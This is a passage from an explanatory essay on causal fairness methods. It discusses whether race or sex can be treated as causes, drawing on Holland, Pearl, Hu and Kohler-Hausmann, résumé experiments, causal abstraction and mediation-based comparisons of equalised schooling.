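But as the Berkeley case showed, judging whether a gap is unfair requires causal assumptions, even if measuring it does not. For example, someone who dismisses a gap in approval rates because group 0 has lower incomes is assuming, among other things, that the bank's past refusals did not help to lower those incomes. Loftus and colleagues argue that a causal model at least makes such assumptions explicit, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

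A larger model does not necessarily require more assumptions, though the critic's argument also relies on the idea that it does. Counterfactual fairness concerns only the classifier, yet it depends on untestable claims about what each individual's life would have been like in another group. The average effect of a subsidy on incomes can be estimated without such claims, even though a subsidy changes the wider system.

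Some claims about the wider system are therefore easier to check than causal claims about the classifier. An agency with too little money for everyone could award the subsidy by lottery and compare the people who received it with those who did not. The trial in Dane County similarly measured the effect of showing judges a risk score, without a causal graph. A lottery would show whether the subsidy helped the people who received it, but not whether it was fair or would work as well on a larger scale.

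## Can race or sex be treated as a cause?

In the lending example from the first section, a rejected applicant in group 0 with an income of 1 would have had an income of 3 in group 1. This calculation changes her group but keeps her background term. Most of the methods in earlier sections also rely on arrows out of A. But if the groups are racial, it is not obvious what it would mean for her to have belonged to group 1. She would arguably be a different person if she had different parents, and if only her skin colour were different, her childhood would have been very unlike that of most people in group 1.

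### "No causation without manipulation"

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Holland wrote in 1986 that causes are only "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". An experimenter can assign a drug but not a person's race, so on this view race is not a cause, and its effect on income is undefined, not just hard to measure.

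Pearl replies that something can be a cause as long as we can set its value within a model. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), which applies this debate to exams, cites his example of the moon, which causes the tides even though nobody can move it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar example from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers.

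These examples show that the slogan is false as a general rule, but they don't settle whether race can be treated as a cause. We can use physics to work out what would change if the moon were further away and what would stay the same, but we have no comparable theory for working out which facts about a person would change if their race were different.

### Is maths a "male-y" thing?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise an objection about modularity, the assumption that one equation in an SCM can change while the others stay the same. Their objection would apply even if experimenters could change anything.

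Hu and Kohler-Hausmann start with religion. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, a relation they call constitutive, as opposed to causal. Suppose a graph nonetheless has one arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass and another to some outcome, such as getting a job. In that model, an analyst could intervene so that all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, and being Catholic would keep all its other effects. Similarly, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule but do not cause it. Removing a hydrogen atom leaves hydroxide, which has different properties, so it does not isolate the effect of the rest of the water.

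They apply this reasoning to the Berkeley admissions case, where Pearl's graph has an arrow from sex to department choice:

1. The graph treats sex and department choice as separate things, linked by a mechanism that could change while everything else stayed the same.
2. But sex is also a social category. Part of its meaning is that more men than women study maths, and that people expect this.
3. Changing the pattern of department choice would therefore change the category itself, and perhaps how admissions committees respond to it.
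4. So the effect that sex would have if men and women chose the same departments may tell us little about the effect it has now.
5. These social meanings are also what makes sex discrimination a special kind of wrong, so an analysis that removes them leaves out what we object to.

To support the last step, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not like rejecting women. The two would be more alike if society steered people with attached earlobes away from maths. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore want researchers to draw diagrams of what constitutes a group and ask how its meaning would change if those constituents changed.

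Steps 2 and 3 are more convincing for a whole society than for one applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine a Catholic who skips Mass. Likewise, one woman's decision to apply for maths instead of history doesn't change what it means to be a woman. A pattern that helps define a group can also have effects over time, since the advice a girl hears at 15 may influence where she applies at 22. The argument therefore casts doubt on calculations that equalise a feature across a whole population and assume nothing else would change, but it doesn't show that every arrow out of A is a mistake.

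The argument also depends on a social account of race and sex, which the paper does not fully defend. Someone who thinks race consists only of ancestry and appearance can still count a person's job and neighbourhood among its effects.

### Which comparison is the right one?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider the claim that Nora would have got into a college if she had not been Latina. Suppose the college requires 80 points and adds 10 to an applicant's exam score if she went to a well-known school. Nora scored 75 at a little-known one. If we change only the race on her application, she still has 75 points and the college rejects her. If we also change her school to the well-known one that a white girl of the same ability would probably have attended, she has 85 points and gets in. The truth of the claim depends on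 which version of Nora we imagine, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that choosing one involves value judgements.

They also ask which theory of race fits counterfactual fairness. The view that races do not exist cannot fit, and they think the view that societies created races through history and power cannot easily fit either. That leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

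Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness fixes only the background terms and lets A's descendants change, as income did in the lending example. Part of Kasirzadeh and Smart's case rests on misreading it as changing a person's race and assuming that everything else about the person stays the same. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) finds a similar assumption on both sides of the wider debate, and argues that an effect of race does not have to be a comparison with all else equal. This allows for social theories of race, but an analyst still has to decide which features should change along with race. Kasirzadeh and Smart sensibly recommend that designers state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and which features they hold fixed and why.

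The US Supreme Court faced such a choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which an employer had fired a man for being gay. As Mossé and colleagues describe the case, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that firing him was sex discrimination. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

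### What résumé experiments can detect

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose treating a decision-maker's perception of a person's race as the cause, instead of the race itself. An experimenter can change this perception. The perception also begins at a definite moment, so an analyst can tell which facts came before it and may be held fixed.

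In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding name, such as Greg, or a Black-sounding one, such as Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls from employers. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in ability cannot explain the gap. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names.

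Such an experiment cannot measure disadvantage that built up before the application. Suppose another employer ignores names and calls back 10% of people with strong résumés and 5% of people with weak ones. A résumé experiment would find no discrimination. But if 60% of real applicants from group 1 have strong résumés and only 20% of those from group 0 do, the employer calls back 8% of group 1 and 6% of group 0. The experiment cannot show why the résumés differ. It also misses discrimination at the interview, and it may be too small to detect a slight bias that adds up to a large disadvantage over many applications.

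Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that focusing on perception does not avoid their objection. They cite research finding that people assumed a lower social class from Black-sounding names and saw a push as more violent when the person pushing was Black. If so, perceiving race affects how the decision-maker understands the rest of the file.

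Their main example is a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged Black and white people with similar arrest records at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had little effect on these decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that identical records can mean different things. Suppose police make an arrest for 40% of minor offences by Black residents and 20% of those by white residents. Two past arrests then suggest about five offences by a Black resident and ten by a white one. A prosecutor who treats these two people alike because their arrest records match is giving the same treatment to people whose conduct probably differed. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on which similarities ought to matter, and no statistical method can settle that.

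This criticism does little to weaken the 2004 experiment. The names changed the employers' decisions, whatever the employers inferred from them. An employer who rejects Jamal because his name suggests poverty has still treated him worse because of a racial cue. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not dispute the moral conclusions of much of this research. Their point matters more when researchers find no difference between people with the same record and conclude there is no discrimination.

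### Dividing race into parts

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, which might include skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. They recommend two kinds of study. One measures the effect of a racial cue, as résumé experiments do. The other measures the effect of a changeable element within a single racial group. For instance, an agency could offer housing vouchers to a random half of eligible Black families and see whether moving raised their incomes.

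The voucher study would provide good evidence about neighbourhoods, but not about how much of the income gap between Black and white families is due to race as a whole. Measuring every element separately might not give the total either, because effects can interact, as they did in one version of the pay example. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that changing one element could alter the whole bundle. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with an experimenter who sends out so many résumés under the name Jamal in one city that the name comes to signal something different there.

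Kilbertus and colleagues take a related approach by intervening on proxies for A, such as a person's name, their appearance or the language they speak at home. They add that datasets often measure A imperfectly anyway. Intervening on proxies suits an audit of a classifier, because the auditor can change the recorded language and run the classifier again. But the result covers only the chosen proxies and does not explain how the groups came to differ in other ways.

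Mossé and colleagues try to recombine the parts of race or sex into a single cause. They imagine a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red, even though nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its shade. It would be a mistake to put "red" and "crimson" in the same graph as separate causes.

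They therefore use two models. One contains race, and the other contains the features that make up race, such as ancestry, appearance, name and schooling. A rule called an alignment specifies which combinations of features correspond to which race. Changing someone's race in the first model means changing enough of these features in the second. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between them. This answers the formal part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, and it allows race to be a real cause of worse treatment even if race is a social construction.

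The two models match exactly only if every way of changing race has the same effect on the outcome. This condition holds for the bird, which pecks at crimson and scarlet alike, but it may not hold for employers. Suppose that changing an applicant's name from Greg to Jamal lowers the chance of a callback by 3 percentage points, while changing their university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 1 point. Race then has no single effect on callbacks unless someone decides how to combine the two. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that whether race explains enough to be useful as a cause is largely an empirical question.

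*Causal Agnosticism about Race* (2024) argues that race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause, so it is reasonable to withhold judgement about whether race is one. One condition is that both groups include people in comparable circumstances. If almost no white families in a dataset are as poor as the poorest Black families, the data cannot show how employers would treat Black and white applicants from families that poor.

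### What would remain if schools were equal?

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend a causal interpretation that does not involve changing anyone's race. It asks how much of a disparity would remain if both groups had the same distribution of some mediator, such as family income or schooling. Here is an invented example:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Went to a well-funded school | 30% | 70% |
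| Have a well-paid job, among those from well-funded schools | 50% | 60% |
| Have a well-paid job, among those from other schools | 30% | 40% |
| Have a well-paid job, overall | 36% | 54% |

If 70% of group 0 had gone to well-funded schools, the share with well-paid jobs would be

Σ_w P(Y = 1 | A = 0, W = w) × P(W = w | A = 1) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 44%.

Here W is the type of school and Y is 1 for people with a well-paid job. Equal schooling would reduce the gap from 18 percentage points to 10. The calculation assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both schooling and jobs within group 0. If wealthier parents both choose better-funded schools and help their children find work, the calculation overstates the effect of schooling on jobs.

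The remaining 10 points could also come from family wealth, neighbourhoods or health, so they are not a measure of discrimination by employers. VanderWeele and Robinson stress that their interpretation depends on whether the analysis adjusts for circumstances early or later in life. Equalising childhood income would leave any disadvantage that began in adulthood in the gap, whereas equalising adult income would also remove some of that disadvantage.

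Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to comparisons of this kind because the results of a decision in an equalised world do not show whether the decision is discriminatory in the actual one. This is a fair criticism of using such comparisons to judge an employer. It does not apply to an education department that wants to know what equal schools would achieve, because the department's question is about an equalised world.

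### Do societal interventions avoid the problem?

A subsidy changes people's incomes, not their race or sex, so an agency can estimate the subsidy's effect without drawing any arrows out of A, the variable for race or sex. A may still matter elsewhere in the analysis, depending on what the agency wants to know.

| Question | Role of A | Must we imagine people in another group? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the subsidy help those who receive it? | None | No |
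| How much does each group gain? | Sorts people into groups | No |
| Does the gap between groups shrink? | Sorts people into groups | No |
| Does anyone benefit too much from belonging to their group? | Changes in the model | Yes |
| Would a rejected person need the same effort in another group? | Changes in the model | Yes |

Bynum and colleagues' plans for New York schools used A only to sort people, but the bound on privilege that Kusner and colleagues proposed and the individual version of fair recourse both depend on the disputed counterfactuals. In the credit-card example, an agency could avoid these counterfactuals by arguing that its subsidy is justified because rejected people in one group are further from approval on average. It could not then claim that the subsidy treats each person as they would have been treated in the other group.

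Sorting people into groups still requires deciding who belongs in each. A person of mixed ancestry may describe herself differently from how employers see her. The agency should therefore choose a classification that suits its purpose, such as one based on employers' perceptions if it is studying hiring.

The constitutive objection also applies when a policy is large enough to change what people associate with a group. Mossé and colleagues distinguish between asking whether someone would have been treated better if she had belonged to another race and asking whether she would have been treated better if her own race had a different social meaning. The second question is close to the one Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to ask, and a large policy could change that social meaning. In the schools example, some employers may avoid applicants from group 0 because they assume its members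 went to poorly funded schools. If schooling became equal and employers noticed, the remaining gap of 10 points might shrink as well. The old equations would not predict this, but the education department could measure the gap again a few years after the schools had changed.
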